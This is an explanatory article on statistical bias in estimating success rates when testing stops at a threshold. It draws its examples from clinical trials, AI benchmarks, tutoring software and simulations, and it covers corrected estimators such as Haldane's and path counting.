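# Estimating success rates from pass counts when testing stops at a threshold

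## What is being estimated, and the ways a test can stop

A success rate is the probability that a system, a person or a treatment passes a given task on a single try. Evaluators can't observe it directly, so they estimate it from records of passes and failures in clinical trials, AI benchmarks, tutoring software and computer simulations. Testers in all these fields often stop early, once they have enough passes to settle their question. This saves money, but it also changes which records can occur and therefore what the fraction "passes divided by attempts" means.

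Suppose an evaluator plans three attempts for system A, runs all three and counts two passes. A second evaluator tests system B on the same task until it has passed twice, which happens on the third attempt. Both record two passes in three attempts. Should a reader draw the same conclusion about the two systems?

System A could have produced its result in three orders: pass-pass-fail, pass-fail-pass or fail-pass-pass. System B could have produced it only in the last two, because its evaluator would have stopped after pass-pass. If the success rate is p, each order has probability p²(1 − p), so the probability of the result is 3p²(1 − p) for A and 2p²(1 − p) for B. At p = 0.5, these are 0.375 and 0.25.

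### Attempts, rates and estimates

An attempt is one independent try at a task, ending in a pass or a failure. Whoever runs the test has to decide what counts as a try. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) tested people on visual puzzles for comparing humans with AI systems, and counted any look at a puzzle longer than five seconds as an attempt. A person who opened a puzzle for three seconds, then came back later and solved it, had made one attempt and passed it. If every look had counted, the same person would have passed one of two attempts.

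The observed pass rate is the number of passes divided by the number of attempts made. It is 2/3, or 0.667, for both A and B, and 8,277/13,405, or 62%, for all the attempts that Chollet and colleagues recorded. The success rate p is the value the observed pass rate would approach if attempts continued forever. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, define a language model's true performance as this kind of limit and approximate it with 80 runs per question, since nobody can run infinitely many trials. The observed pass rate can be far from p when there are few attempts. With a fixed number of attempts and a p of 0.5, it typically differs from p by about 0.29 (one standard deviation) after three attempts and about 0.06 after 80.

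Attempts are independent when the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. The probability of a sequence is then the product of the probabilities of its results: at p = 0.5, pass-fail-pass has probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The formulas below also assume that p stays the same. A language model that answers the same prompt afresh each time comes close to meeting both conditions, but a person doesn't, because people remember earlier attempts. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes one remedy, used for a later benchmark of small game-like environments: each participant saw an environment once and had one attempt to beat it. The attempts at any one environment then come from different people, and p becomes the chance that a random person from that pool succeeds. In the earlier puzzle study, some participants returned to puzzles they had failed, so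 their later attempts were not independent of their first.

An estimator is a rule that turns a record into a guess at p. The observed pass rate is one estimator. Another adds one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to the record before dividing passes by attempts, so two passes in three attempts give 3/5, or 0.6. The bias of an estimator is its average over many repetitions of the same test, minus the true value. If the number of attempts is fixed at three and p = 0.5, the observed pass rate is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, with probabilities 0.125, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.125. Its average is 0.5, so its bias is zero. When testing stops at a threshold of passes, the average of the observed pass rate is higher than p.

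The likelihood is the probability of the recorded results, treated as a function of p. For pass-fail-pass it is p²(1 − p), which is 0.125 at p = 0.5, peaks at 0.148 at p = 2/3, and falls to 0.081 at p = 0.9. The likelihoods for A and B are different constant multiples of this function. Some statisticians conclude that the two evaluators have learned exactly the same about p, while others object that the two tests would behave differently if repeated.

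A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution for p before the results. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total is one, gives the posterior, the distribution for p after the results. Suppose an evaluator thinks that p is either 0.5 or 0.9, with equal probability. After pass-fail-pass, the posterior probability that p is 0.5 is 0.125/(0.125 + 0.081), or 0.61. A uniform prior treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. With this prior, the posterior mean after the same results is 0.6, the same as with the imaginary pass and failure. Three attempts still leave p quite uncertain, since the middle 95% of the posterior, called a 95% credible interval, runs from 0.19 to 0.93. Hariri and colleagues use the uniform prior for language models and prove that it ranks them in the same order as their average accuracy when each model has the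 same number of runs.

### Stopping rules

A stopping rule determines, from the results so far, whether to make another attempt. *Sequential estimation in the group testing problem* (2016), drawing on work by Girshick and colleagues from 1946, represents many such rules as boundaries on a grid. Testing starts at the corner of the grid. Each pass moves one step to the right, each failure moves one step up, and testing ends on reaching a boundary point.

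With a fixed number of attempts n, the boundary consists of every point n steps from the corner. The number of passes s follows the binomial distribution, with probability C(n, s) pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ, where C(n, s) is the number of orders in which s passes can fall among n attempts. C(3, 2) is 3, which gives system A's formula. AI evaluators often fix the number of attempts. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, calculates that a suite of 200 tasks, with 1,000 questions each and five repetitions of every question, requires one million calls to a single model. The number of attempts can still vary under a fixed plan. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports exactly 10 people per environment, but ARC Prize's published table for the 25 public environments lists between 10 and 54 plays for each.

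Instead of fixing the attempts, an evaluator can fix the passes and continue until the r-th one arrives. Mendo (2010), in *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling*, credits the first discussion of this rule to Haldane in 1945. The number of attempts n now follows the negative binomial distribution, with probability C(n − 1, r − 1) pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ. The last attempt has to be a pass, so only the other r − 1 passes can move about among the first n − 1 places. For r = 2 and n = 3 that leaves two orders, as for system B. (Some textbooks count the failures before the r-th pass, which is n − r.)

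This rule takes r/p attempts on average, so two passes take about 4 attempts at p = 0.5 and 200 at p = 0.01. Because the test runs longer when passes are rare, it suits rare events, and *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025), a review of when to end computer simulations, notes that the rule is reliable for estimating their probabilities. An engineer who suspects that a design fails about once in 10,000 simulated runs can stop after 100 failures (the "passes" here) instead of choosing the number of runs in advance. This takes about a million runs if the suspicion is right, and the number varies by only about 10% around its mean, however rare the event is. The rule's weakness is that the test never stops if the event cannot happen.

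A cap on enrolment removes the weakness. *Exact sequential single-arm trial design with curtailment for binary endpoint* (Inao and Yokota, 2023) presents a design for rare-cancer trials that stop at a set number of responders or a maximum enrolment. In one example, the response rate to beat is 0.1 and the investigators hope for 0.55. The trial stops at four responders or nine patients, whichever comes first. A drug with a response rate of 0.1 would reach four responders in under 1% of such trials, and one with a rate of 0.55 would do so in about 83%. Because the threshold stays at four throughout, the staff always know how many more responses they need, even while some patients' results are pending.

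The same trial also stops if none of its first six patients respond, since the remaining three could not include the four responders it needs. Statisticians call this curtailment. Under the exact rule in *How Many Posterior Samples?* (2026), a test stops at the first point where every possible completion leads to the same decision. The decision always matches that of the full test, so the error rates do too. In *Clinical Trial Design Using A Stopped Negative Binomial Distribution*, DeVeaux, Kane and Zelterman (2015) work through a trial of up to 17 patients that ends in success at seven responders or in failure at 11 non-responders. At a response rate of 0.2, it needs 14 patients on average.

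Other testers stop when the success rate reaches a set level. Scilab-RL's *Setting early stopping values*, documentation for software that trains AI agents by trial and error, describes a default that ends training once the average success rate over the last three evaluations reaches 0.9. Biologists use similar rules to decide when an animal has learned something. In *Multiple factors affect discrimination learning performance, but not between-individual variation*, a study of wild birds choosing between feeders, the criterion was 80% correct over 20 consecutive visits. Of the 221 birds that met it in the first experiment, 55 were correct on fewer than 80% of all their later visits.

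A more formal method of this kind is Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which *AgentAssay* (2026) applies to AI agents. After each attempt, the tester divides the probability of the results under one success rate by their probability under another, and stops when the ratio is large or small enough. For rates of 0.9 and 0.8, this means stopping when the running pass rate differs from about 0.855 by more than a margin that shrinks with each attempt. If the agent's true rate is 0.9, the test takes about 52 attempts on average, compared with 109 for the equivalent plan with a fixed number of attempts.

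Tutoring software often ends practice after a streak of correct answers. On the tutoring site ASSISTments, students work on some problem sets until they get three right in a row, according to the page *description of a skill builder*. The ALEKS system also has a stopping rule for failure, which Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues describe in *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds*. Five wrong answers in a row end the session on a topic, and the software suggests another. In AI testing, *Early Stopping*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software Inspect, suggests skipping the remaining repetitions of a question once a model has answered it consistently right or wrong.

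Without a cap on attempts, anyone with p above zero eventually gets the streak. Three in a row takes 14 attempts on average at p = 0.5, and 3.7 at p = 0.9. Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues (2025) object in *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?* that a single typing slip resets a competent student's streak. They also criticize using the success rate over the last few answers, because it is 50% both for a student who alternates right and wrong and for one who gets three wrong and then three right, though the second has more plausibly learned the skill. Streaks do not fit the grid picture either, because two records with the same totals can lead to different decisions.

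Finally, an evaluator can stop when the estimate is precise enough. Pilditch presents optstop, a tool that ends testing when the credible interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as 0.05, or has stopped shrinking. In nine validation runs, it would have cut 57% to 97% of the planned trials, and scores from the shortened runs differed from the full-run scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Very low success rates need extra care because an unbroken run of failures soon produces a narrow interval. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, the institute's introduction to the tool, points out that finding one rare success can be the whole purpose of a test, so optstop requires more data when the estimated rate is below 1%.

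### The two-pass test

A small test with a cap can illustrate much of the reasoning about thresholds. This two-pass test stops at the second pass or after five attempts, whichever comes first, and it can end in six ways.

| Result | Why testing ended | Possible orders | Probability | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | second pass | 1 | p² | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 2 of 3 | second pass | 2 | 2p²(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.064 |
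| 2 of 4 | second pass | 3 | 3p²(1 − p)² | 0.1875 | 0.0768 |
| 2 of 5 | second pass | 4 | 4p²(1 − p)³ | 0.125 | 0.08192 |
| 1 of 5 | cap | 5 | 5p(1 − p)⁴ | 0.15625 | 0.4096 |
| 0 of 5 | cap | 1 | (1 − p)⁵ | 0.03125 | 0.32768 |

The first four rows are negative binomial probabilities with r = 2, and the last two are binomial probabilities with n = 5. Inao and Yokota write the probability of every outcome in their trials as c pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ, where c is the number of orders the stopping rule permits. In these formulas, the rule affects only c and which results can occur.

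Adding the first four rows gives the chance of reaching two passes, which is 0.8125 at p = 0.5 and about 0.26 at p = 0.2. This equals the chance of at least two passes in five fixed attempts, and DeVeaux and colleagues prove that the equality holds for any threshold and cap. Early stopping therefore does not change the verdict, and it reduces the average number of attempts to about 3.6 at p = 0.5. But it does change the observed pass rates. Results such as 3 of 5 and 4 of 5 can no longer occur. At p = 0.5, a quarter of all tests end with a perfect 2 of 2, compared with one in 32 perfect scores under five fixed attempts.

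Chollet and colleagues kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved, and between 2 and 10 people tried each one. A two-pass requirement like this determines which puzzles are kept, but it is a stopping rule only if testing on a puzzle ends as soon as two people have solved it.

An evaluator who needs only the verdict could curtail the two-pass test as well, by stopping at the fourth failure. Four straight failures would then end the test at 0 of 4, with probability (1 − p)⁴. At p = 0.5, this probability is 0.0625, and the probability of 1 of 5 would drop from 0.15625 to 0.125. The verdict would never change, but after four straight failures the evaluator would lose the fifth result, which carries some information about p.

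## Why passes divided by attempts misleads

The bias of the two-pass test follows directly from the table of its outcomes. Multiplying each observed pass rate by its probability, and adding the results, gives at p = 0.5:

0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 2/3 + 0.1875 × 1/2 + 0.125 × 2/5 + 0.15625 × 1/5 + 0.03125 × 0 = 0.592

The system passes half of its attempts, but its observed pass rate averages 0.592, a bias of +0.092. The first four terms, which come from tests that reach two passes, add up to 0.560. These tests make up 81.25% of the total, so their average pass rate is 0.560/0.8125, or 0.690. Tests that run out of attempts have an average pass rate of 0.03125/0.1875, or 0.167.

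"Unbiased" can also mean that an estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, which *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* (Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, 2021) calls median-unbiased. The observed pass rate in the two-pass test is not median-unbiased either. At p = 0.5, it is too high in 50% of tests and too low in 31%.

In a single two-pass test, chance matters more than bias, because the observed pass rate has a standard deviation of 0.29 and a bias of about 0.092. Averaging more tests reduces the chance error but not the bias. The average of 1,000 such tests has a standard deviation of only 0.009 but is still about 0.092 too high.

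### How a lucky start survives

If the evaluator ignored the stopping rule and always made all five attempts, a test that opened with two passes would collect another 1.5 passes, on average, from the remaining three attempts and finish at 3.5/5, or 0.7. Under the stopping rule it finishes at 1.0, which is 0.3 higher, because testing ends before any later failures can lower the rate.

A test that gets its second pass on the third attempt has a pass rate of 0.667 when it stops, but would average 0.6 over all five attempts. If the second pass comes on the fourth attempt, the average is 0.5 whether or not the test stops there, and the remaining tests make all five attempts. Stopping on the second attempt and stopping on the third each have a probability of 0.25, so the total bias is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.067, or 0.092.

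Unlucky starts do not offset this upward bias, because a test that opens with two failures continues, and its later attempts raise its average to 0.3. If testing also stopped after two failures, the zeros would cancel out the perfect scores.

The effect is stronger when testing stops at the first pass, with no cap. The record then always has one pass, so the observed pass rate is 1/n, where n is the number of attempts. The first attempt passes with probability p, the first pass comes on the second attempt with probability p(1 − p), and so on. The average observed pass rate is therefore:

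p × 1 + p(1 − p) × 1/2 + p(1 − p)² × 1/3 + …

The first term equals p, so the remaining terms are the bias. The series x + x²/2 + x³/3 + … equals ln(1/(1 − x)), and setting x = 1 − p turns the average into p ln(1/p)/(1 − p). *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) uses this formula as its opening example of bias from stopping. At p = 0.1 the formula gives 0.256, so a true rate of 10% appears as about 26%. At p = 0.01 it gives 0.047, nearly five times the true value.

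When testing stops at the first pass, dividing passes by attempts overestimates the success rate on average, because the average of 1/n is larger than 1 divided by the average of n, where n is the number of attempts. At p = 0.1, the test takes 10 attempts on average, and one pass in ten attempts would give the correct rate. But one test in ten passes on the first attempt and gives an estimate of 100%, which is 90 percentage points too high, while a very long test gives an estimate less than 10 points too low.

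### Which rules push the estimate up or down

Stopping on failures instead of passes swaps their roles, so the observed pass rate is too low on average. If testing ends at the second failure or after five attempts, whichever comes first, the observed pass rate averages 0.408 when the true success rate is 0.5. Similarly, an engineer who runs a system until it first fails will tend to underrate it. If the true success rate is 90%, the observed pass rate averages about 74%.

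Shin and colleagues give a general condition for the direction of the bias. They study the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which an experimenter repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown payoffs. Testing one system is the special case with a single option. They call a stopping rule optimistic if improving one result, with the others unchanged, never makes the test longer. They prove that under such a rule, the expected value of the observed average is never below the true mean. The two-pass test qualifies because turning a failure into a pass can only make the second pass come sooner.

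A 1968 theorem by Starr and Woodroofe covered rules that stop when the running average first rises above a preset boundary. The newer condition also covers the tutoring rule of three right answers in a row, since changing a wrong answer to a right one can't delay the streak. A student's share of right answers at the moment of "mastery" therefore overestimates, on average, the chance of answering correctly, even if that chance never changed during practice.

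Rules that can stop on either passes or failures don't meet the condition, and the sign of their bias can depend on p. For example, a best-of-three test ends at two passes or two failures. At p = 0.5 the upward and downward biases cancel. The observed pass rate averages 0.832 at p = 0.8 and 0.168 at p = 0.2, so the test exaggerates the difference between good and bad systems. Adding a stop at the fourth failure to the two-pass test has a smaller effect, lowering the average at p = 0.5 from 0.592 to 0.585.

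Choosing which system to test next also biases pass rates. If an evaluator compares several systems and gives more attempts to whichever is ahead, a system with an unlucky start gets few chances to recover, so the observed pass rates are too low on average. Reporting only the winner has the opposite effect. Shin and colleagues show that the combined bias can be positive or negative. They object to an earlier paper whose title said that adaptively collected data has a negative bias, because its proof covered only a fixed option examined at a fixed time.

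### Adding up attempts instead of averaging rates

The totals from many tests give a much better estimate of p than the separate rates do. In the two-pass test at p = 0.5, the first and second attempts always take place, the third takes place with probability 0.75, the fourth with probability 0.5 and the fifth with probability 0.3125. The expected number of attempts is the sum of these probabilities, 1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.3125 = 3.5625.

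Each attempt the evaluator makes passes with probability 0.5, because the decision to make it depends only on earlier results, which don't affect the new one. The expected number of attempts is 3.5625, so the expected number of passes is 0.5 × 3.5625, or 1.78125. By Wald's identity, expected passes equal p times expected attempts for any stopping rule that uses only the results so far, as long as the expected number of attempts is finite. The identity fails if the evaluator may discard an attempt after seeing its result.

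Imagine 32 two-pass tests whose results fall exactly in the expected proportions:

| Result | Tests | Passes | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 of 3 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| 2 of 4 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 0 of 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 32 | 57 | 114 |

The pooled rate is 57/114, or 0.5, while the average of the 32 separate rates is 0.592. The average gives 2 passes in 2 attempts the same weight as 0 passes in 5, though the second test has more than twice as many attempts. The pooled rate counts every attempt equally, so the long tests, which were mostly unlucky, are weighted by their number of attempts.

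Shin and colleagues use the same identity to derive an exact formula for the bias, which is the negative of the covariance between the observed pass rate and the number of attempts, divided by the expected number of attempts. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Here it is −0.327, which is negative because high pass rates come with fewer attempts. Dividing 0.327 by the expected 3.5625 attempts gives a bias of 0.092 again. The bias is zero if the number of attempts is unrelated to the observed pass rate.

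Pooling works only with many tests. With a single test, the pooled rate is the observed pass rate, with its full bias. With ten tests, the bias falls to about 0.008. The pool must also include the tests that did not reach two passes, since pooling only the 26 that did gives 52/84, or 0.619. Finally, the tests must share one success rate, because harder tasks use more attempts and would otherwise dominate the total.

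### How large a test has to be

A higher threshold reduces the effect of a lucky start. If testing stops at the r-th pass with no cap, the bias is close to p(1 − p)/r once r is large. At p = 0.5, the bias is about 0.025 with a threshold of 10 passes and 0.0025 with a threshold of 100. An engineer who simulates a rare fault until it has occurred 100 times overstates its probability, on average, by only about 1% of its value, and the random error is about ten times as large.

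Clinical trials usually check their results at a few planned points instead of after every patient. Statisticians call these group sequential trials, and each check an interim analysis. Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues (2022), in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II*, give a formula by Emerson for the bias of a trial with one interim analysis that stops if the treatment looks good enough. It amounts to a product of three factors:

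bias = (share of the information still to come) × (standard error at the interim analysis) × φ(d)

Here d is the distance between the stopping boundary and the true effect, measured in interim standard errors, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve, which is 0.399 at d = 0 and 0.054 at d = 2. The bias is largest when the true effect is exactly at the boundary, where testing has an even chance of stopping.

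Robertson and colleagues apply this to MUSEC, a trial of cannabis extract for muscle stiffness in multiple sclerosis. The effect is the share of patients who felt relief on the extract minus the share who felt relief on placebo. At the interim analysis, about 20% of the information was still to come, the standard error was 0.057, and the trial would have stopped at a difference of about 0.158. If the true difference is 0.14, then d is 0.32 and the bias is about 0.004. In 100,000 simulated trials, the average estimate was 0.144.

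Berckmoes, Ivanova and Molenberghs (2017), in *On the sample mean after a group sequential trial*, prove a limit on the bias for any number of interim analyses, assuming outcomes that follow a bell curve. If a single outcome has standard deviation σ, and there are L analyses, the first after m outcomes, the bias is at most about 1.6σL/√m. The stopping rule can be almost any rule based on the running total, including one that involves a random draw. For a fixed L, the bias therefore falls to zero at least as fast as 1/√m, and the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) does so at least as fast as 1/m.

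They also show that these rates cannot be improved in general. In their example, the true mean is zero, σ is 1, and the trial stops after m outcomes if the total is zero or higher and otherwise continues to 2m. The bias is 1/(2√(2πm)), which is 0.02 at m = 100, about an eighth of the guaranteed limit. The mean squared error is 3/(4m), so the typical error at m = 100 is 0.087. The bias and the typical error shrink at the same rate, so the bias is 23% of the typical error at any trial size. This case is unfavourable because the boundary is exactly at the true mean. With a true mean of 0.2, Emerson's formula gives a bias below 0.003 at m = 100.

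Berckmoes and colleagues also simulated pass-fail outcomes, with up to 400 attempts and 1,000 simulated tests for each setting. At three points, the simulated evaluator stopped with a probability that depended on the running pass rate. In one version, the chance of stopping rose from 50% after nothing but failures to 98% after nothing but passes. In another, it fell from 50% to 2%. These are the biases at p = 0.5:

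| Interim analyses after | Stopping likelier after passes | Stopping likelier after failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 and 6 attempts | +0.033 | −0.080 |
| 5, 10 and 15 | +0.017 | −0.033 |
| 10, 20 and 30 | +0.004 | −0.019 |
| 25, 50 and 75 | +0.001 | −0.007 |
| 50, 100 and 150 | −0.002 | −0.005 |
| 100, 200 and 300 | 0.000 | −0.001 |

In the passes column, the values from the third row down are too small to distinguish from simulation noise. The failures column has larger biases because its tests differ more in length. In the top row, tests that were more likely to stop after passes averaged 8 attempts, since most stopped at the first opportunity whatever the results. Tests that were more likely to stop after failures averaged 233, because many ended after a bad start but a good start usually led to hundreds more attempts.

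Berckmoes and colleagues conclude that the ordinary average is safe in many realistic trials, as long as the first analysis does not come too early. That is reasonable for trials with hundreds of patients, but it doesn't apply to an evaluator who may stop after two attempts.

A large expected number of attempts does not guarantee an accurate pass rate either. Suppose an evaluator stops if the first attempt passes and otherwise makes a million attempts. At p = 0.5, the test takes about 500,000 attempts on average, yet half of all tests end with a perfect score after one attempt, and the observed pass rate averages 0.75. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits*, give a similar counterexample, in which the first observation determines which of two sources supplies all the later ones. The observed average is sure to approach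 the true value only if the actual number of attempts, not just its expected value, grows without limit.

### Bias among tests that ended the same way

So far the averages have mostly covered every test, however it ended. A reader who knows how a test ended may care more about conditional bias, which can be far larger. For the two-pass test:

| True p | Chance of two passes | Average of all tests | Average if two passes | Average if fewer |
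|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.263 | 0.236 | 0.586 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.813 | 0.592 | 0.690 | 0.167 |
| 0.8 | 0.993 | 0.859 | 0.863 | 0.190 |

Among tests that reach two passes, passes divided by attempts averages 0.586 for a system with p = 0.2 and 0.690 for one with p = 0.5. The real gap of 0.3 shrinks to about 0.1 because the ratio in these tests can't fall below 2/5.

Early stopping causes only part of the excess. If the evaluator always made five attempts, the tests with at least two passes would still average 0.577 at p = 0.5. Sorting tests by their results therefore accounts for 0.077 of the excess, and early stopping accounts for the other 0.113. Among tests with fewer than two passes, sorting accounts for the whole shortfall, because the evaluator made all five attempts on those tests.

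Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020), in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove that this pattern is general. They consider a test that stops when the running average reaches an upper boundary or when the number of observations reaches a cap. The observed average is too high overall and among tests that reach the boundary, but too low among those that hit the cap. They also simulated 100,000 tests on bell-curve data with a true mean of zero and a cap of 10 observations, using an unusually lenient boundary to make the differences easy to see. All three biases had the predicted signs.

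In their example, a company tests several prototypes of an online service and drops those whose average revenue never reaches the boundary. The dropped prototypes are better, on average, than their results, but a manager who has heard that such tests exaggerate might mistakenly assume they are even worse. Systems that fail a two-pass test are also better, on average, than their results.

Shin and colleagues find that when testing stops at either an upper or a lower boundary, as when comparing two options, the observed difference is exaggerated toward "the direction of decision", whether or not the decision is correct.

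In the MUSEC simulations, the overall bias of 0.004 also combines two larger biases in opposite directions. With a true difference of 0.14, the 37% of trials that stopped early gave estimates averaging 0.197, while those that continued averaged 0.113. With a true difference of 0.10, only 15% stopped early, but their estimates averaged 0.188, nearly double the true difference. The early estimates were this high because a trial had to show a difference of about 0.158 before it could stop.

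### Whether conditional bias is the wrong worry

Some statisticians think concern about early stopping is overdone. Robertson and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues, and Goodman, for the view that group sequential trials that stop early do not produce materially biased estimates. They also cite Schou and colleagues, who consider meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, and argue that removing such trials causes substantial bias while including them causes little.

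The 32 two-pass tests illustrate Schou's point. An analyst who distrusts early stopping might keep only the ten tests that ran to five attempts. Those tests contain 13 passes in 50 attempts, a pooled rate of 0.26, although the true rate is 0.5. The estimate is too low because it leaves out the tests that stopped early, whose pooled rate is too high and would have balanced the low rate of the long tests.

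The largest conditional biases also tend to be rare. Robertson and colleagues describe calculations for trials of 40, 100 and 620 patients with one analysis halfway through. Small trials that stopped early badly overstated the effect, but when the true effect was small, they almost never stopped early. Focusing on one kind of ending also makes an estimate less precise, because when a test stops is evidence about the success rate, and an estimate that takes the ending as given loses that evidence. In the MUSEC simulations with a true difference of 0.14, the standard error was 0.054 for an estimate with no overall bias and 0.071 for one with no conditional bias.

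The objection to averaging over all possible trials is that a scientist has only one trial and knows when it stopped. Troendle and Yu, quoted by Robertson and colleagues, point out that an estimate can be too high after early stops and too low after late ones, yet unbiased overall. They ask whether this leaves the scientist who knows when the trial stopped "any happier". Fan and colleagues, quoted in the same paper, recommend using conditional methods in addition to overall ones. Robertson and colleagues see value in both but slightly prefer conditional estimates. The choice can change the direction of the correction. For MUSEC, which continued past its interim analysis, removing the overall bias lowers the estimate, while removing the conditional bias raises it.

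The right choice depends largely on which tests the reader sees. For a reader who combines every test, including the failures, the overall bias is the one that matters, and pooling the attempts removes most of it. A reader who sees only the successes, such as a user of a benchmark that keeps only tasks solved by at least two people, has no failures to balance them, so the conditional bias applies in full. This bias depends on the unknown p, so subtracting a fixed amount can't remove it. Successful two-pass tests overstate the success rate by an average of 0.39 at p = 0.2, but by only 0.06 at p = 0.8.

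## Point estimates that correct for the stopping rule

When testing stops at the r-th pass, with no cap on attempts, an evaluator can remove the bias by subtracting one from both the number of passes and the number of attempts. If the r-th pass comes on attempt n, the corrected estimate is (r − 1)/(n − 1) instead of r/n, so two passes in three attempts give 1/2 rather than 2/3. Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, proved that this estimate equals the success rate on average. *Inverse Statistical Variates* (1945), a note in *Nature*, describes his method as a way of using a haemacytometer, an instrument for counting blood cells, by stopping the count at a fixed number of cells.

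A test that stops at the r-th pass ends on attempt n with probability C(n − 1, r − 1) pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ, where p is the true success rate. Multiplying this by the estimate, (r − 1)/(n − 1), turns C(n − 1, r − 1) into C(n − 2, r − 2), which gives p times the probability that a test with a threshold of r − 1 passes would stop on attempt n − 1. Those probabilities add up to one over all values of n, so the average estimate is p. The threshold must be at least two, as Mendo (2009) states in *Estimation of a Probability with Guaranteed Normalized Mean Absolute Error*.

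For ten passes in 20 attempts, the corrected estimate is 9/19, or 0.474. Haldane's approximate variance is r(n − r)/(n²(n − 1)), which gives a standard deviation of 0.115 here. The correction lowers the raw rate of 0.5 by 0.026, which is small compared with the random error.

### Counting the possible orders

Haldane's formula does not cover a test with a cap, because a result such as 1 of 5 need not end with a pass. Girshick, Mosteller and Savage published a more general method in 1946, which Bibbona and Rubba (2011) explain in *Boundary crossing Random Walks, clinical trials and multinomial sequential estimation*. The evaluator counts the orders of passes and failures that could have led to the result. The estimate is the fraction of those orders that begin with a pass.

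In the two-pass test, a result of 2 passes in 4 attempts can arise as pass-fail-fail-pass, fail-pass-fail-pass or fail-fail-pass-pass. One of these three orders begins with a pass, so the estimate is 1/3.

| Result | Orders | Orders beginning with a pass | Estimate | Probability at p = 0.5 | Estimate × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
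| 2 of 4 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.125 | 0.03125 |
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 1/5 | 0.15625 | 0.03125 |
| 0 of 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.03125 | 0 |

The last column adds up to exactly 0.5, compared with 0.592 for the observed pass rate.

The method works because all orders of passes and failures with the same totals are equally likely. The estimate is therefore the probability that the first attempt passed, given how the test ended. Averaged over every possible ending, this equals the probability that the first attempt passes, which is p under any stopping rule because the first attempt always takes place.

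An evaluator could also report 1 if the first attempt passed and 0 if it failed. This estimate is unbiased too, but at p = 0.5 its standard deviation is 0.5, compared with 0.31 for the path count. Replacing a crude unbiased estimate with its average given the final totals is called Rao-Blackwellization, and it never increases the variance.

A result of 2 of 2 still gives an estimate of 1, because the only possible order of results begins with a pass. The method offsets this by lowering the estimates for 2 of 3, 2 of 4 and 2 of 5. Results below the threshold keep their observed pass rates.

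Tarafdar, Sultana and Sinha (2020), in *Unbiased Sequential Binomial/Trinomial Parameter(s) Estimation*, apply the method to a test that ends at three passes or five failures. If the test lasts seven attempts, it can end with three passes and four failures or with two passes and five failures. The observed pass rates are 0.43 and 0.29, but the path count gives 1/3 for both. In either case the first six attempts contained two passes and four failures, and only the deciding attempt differed. (Their printed table has 1 for three passes and four failures, because of a miscount.)

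### When there is only one unbiased estimate

For the two-pass test, the path count gives the only estimate based on the final totals that is unbiased at every p. The differences between any other unbiased estimate and this one would have to average zero at every p. At p = 0 the only possible result is 0 of 5, so the difference there must be zero. Dividing the remaining terms by p and setting p to zero again leaves only 1 of 5, so that difference must also be zero. After division by p², the last four terms form a polynomial in 1 − p, which is zero everywhere only if all four differences are zero.

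The path count is the only bounded unbiased estimate if testing is certain to end and the totals at which it continues have no gaps. For example, if a test continues after one pass in four attempts and after three in four, it must also continue after two in four. Savage gave this general condition in 1947, and Bibbona and Rubba extend it to attempts with more than two outcomes.

If a stopping rule has a gap, more than one estimate can be unbiased, and some may not be possible success rates. Suppose testing ends after two attempts if they disagree and otherwise continues to a third. An evaluator could add 0.1 to the path-count estimate for 1 of 2, and subtract 0.2 from the estimates for 2 of 3 and 1 of 3, without changing the average estimate at any p. The estimate for 1 of 3 would then be −0.2.

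### Cancer trials that recruit in stages

Jung and Kim brought path counting to phase II cancer trials in 2004. These mid-sized trials measure how many patients respond to a drug. They often recruit in stages and stop between stages if too few patients respond. In these trials, the path count has to cover every way the responders could have been divided among the stages.

Consider a trial that treats ten patients, stops if no more than one responds and otherwise treats ten more. If four of the 20 respond, the first ten must have included two, three or four of the responders. The number of possible orders is:

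C(10, 2) × C(10, 2) + C(10, 3) × C(10, 1) + C(10, 4) × C(10, 0) = 3,435

Suppose a trial stops after 10 patients if at most one has responded, and otherwise continues to 20. If it ends with 4 responders among 20 patients, there are 3,435 possible orderings of the outcomes that would have let it continue past the tenth patient. Of these, 849 begin with a responder, so the corrected estimate of the response rate is 849/3,435, or 0.247. The observed rate is 4/20, or 0.2. In this design, the observed rate is too low on average because the trial stops early only after poor results.

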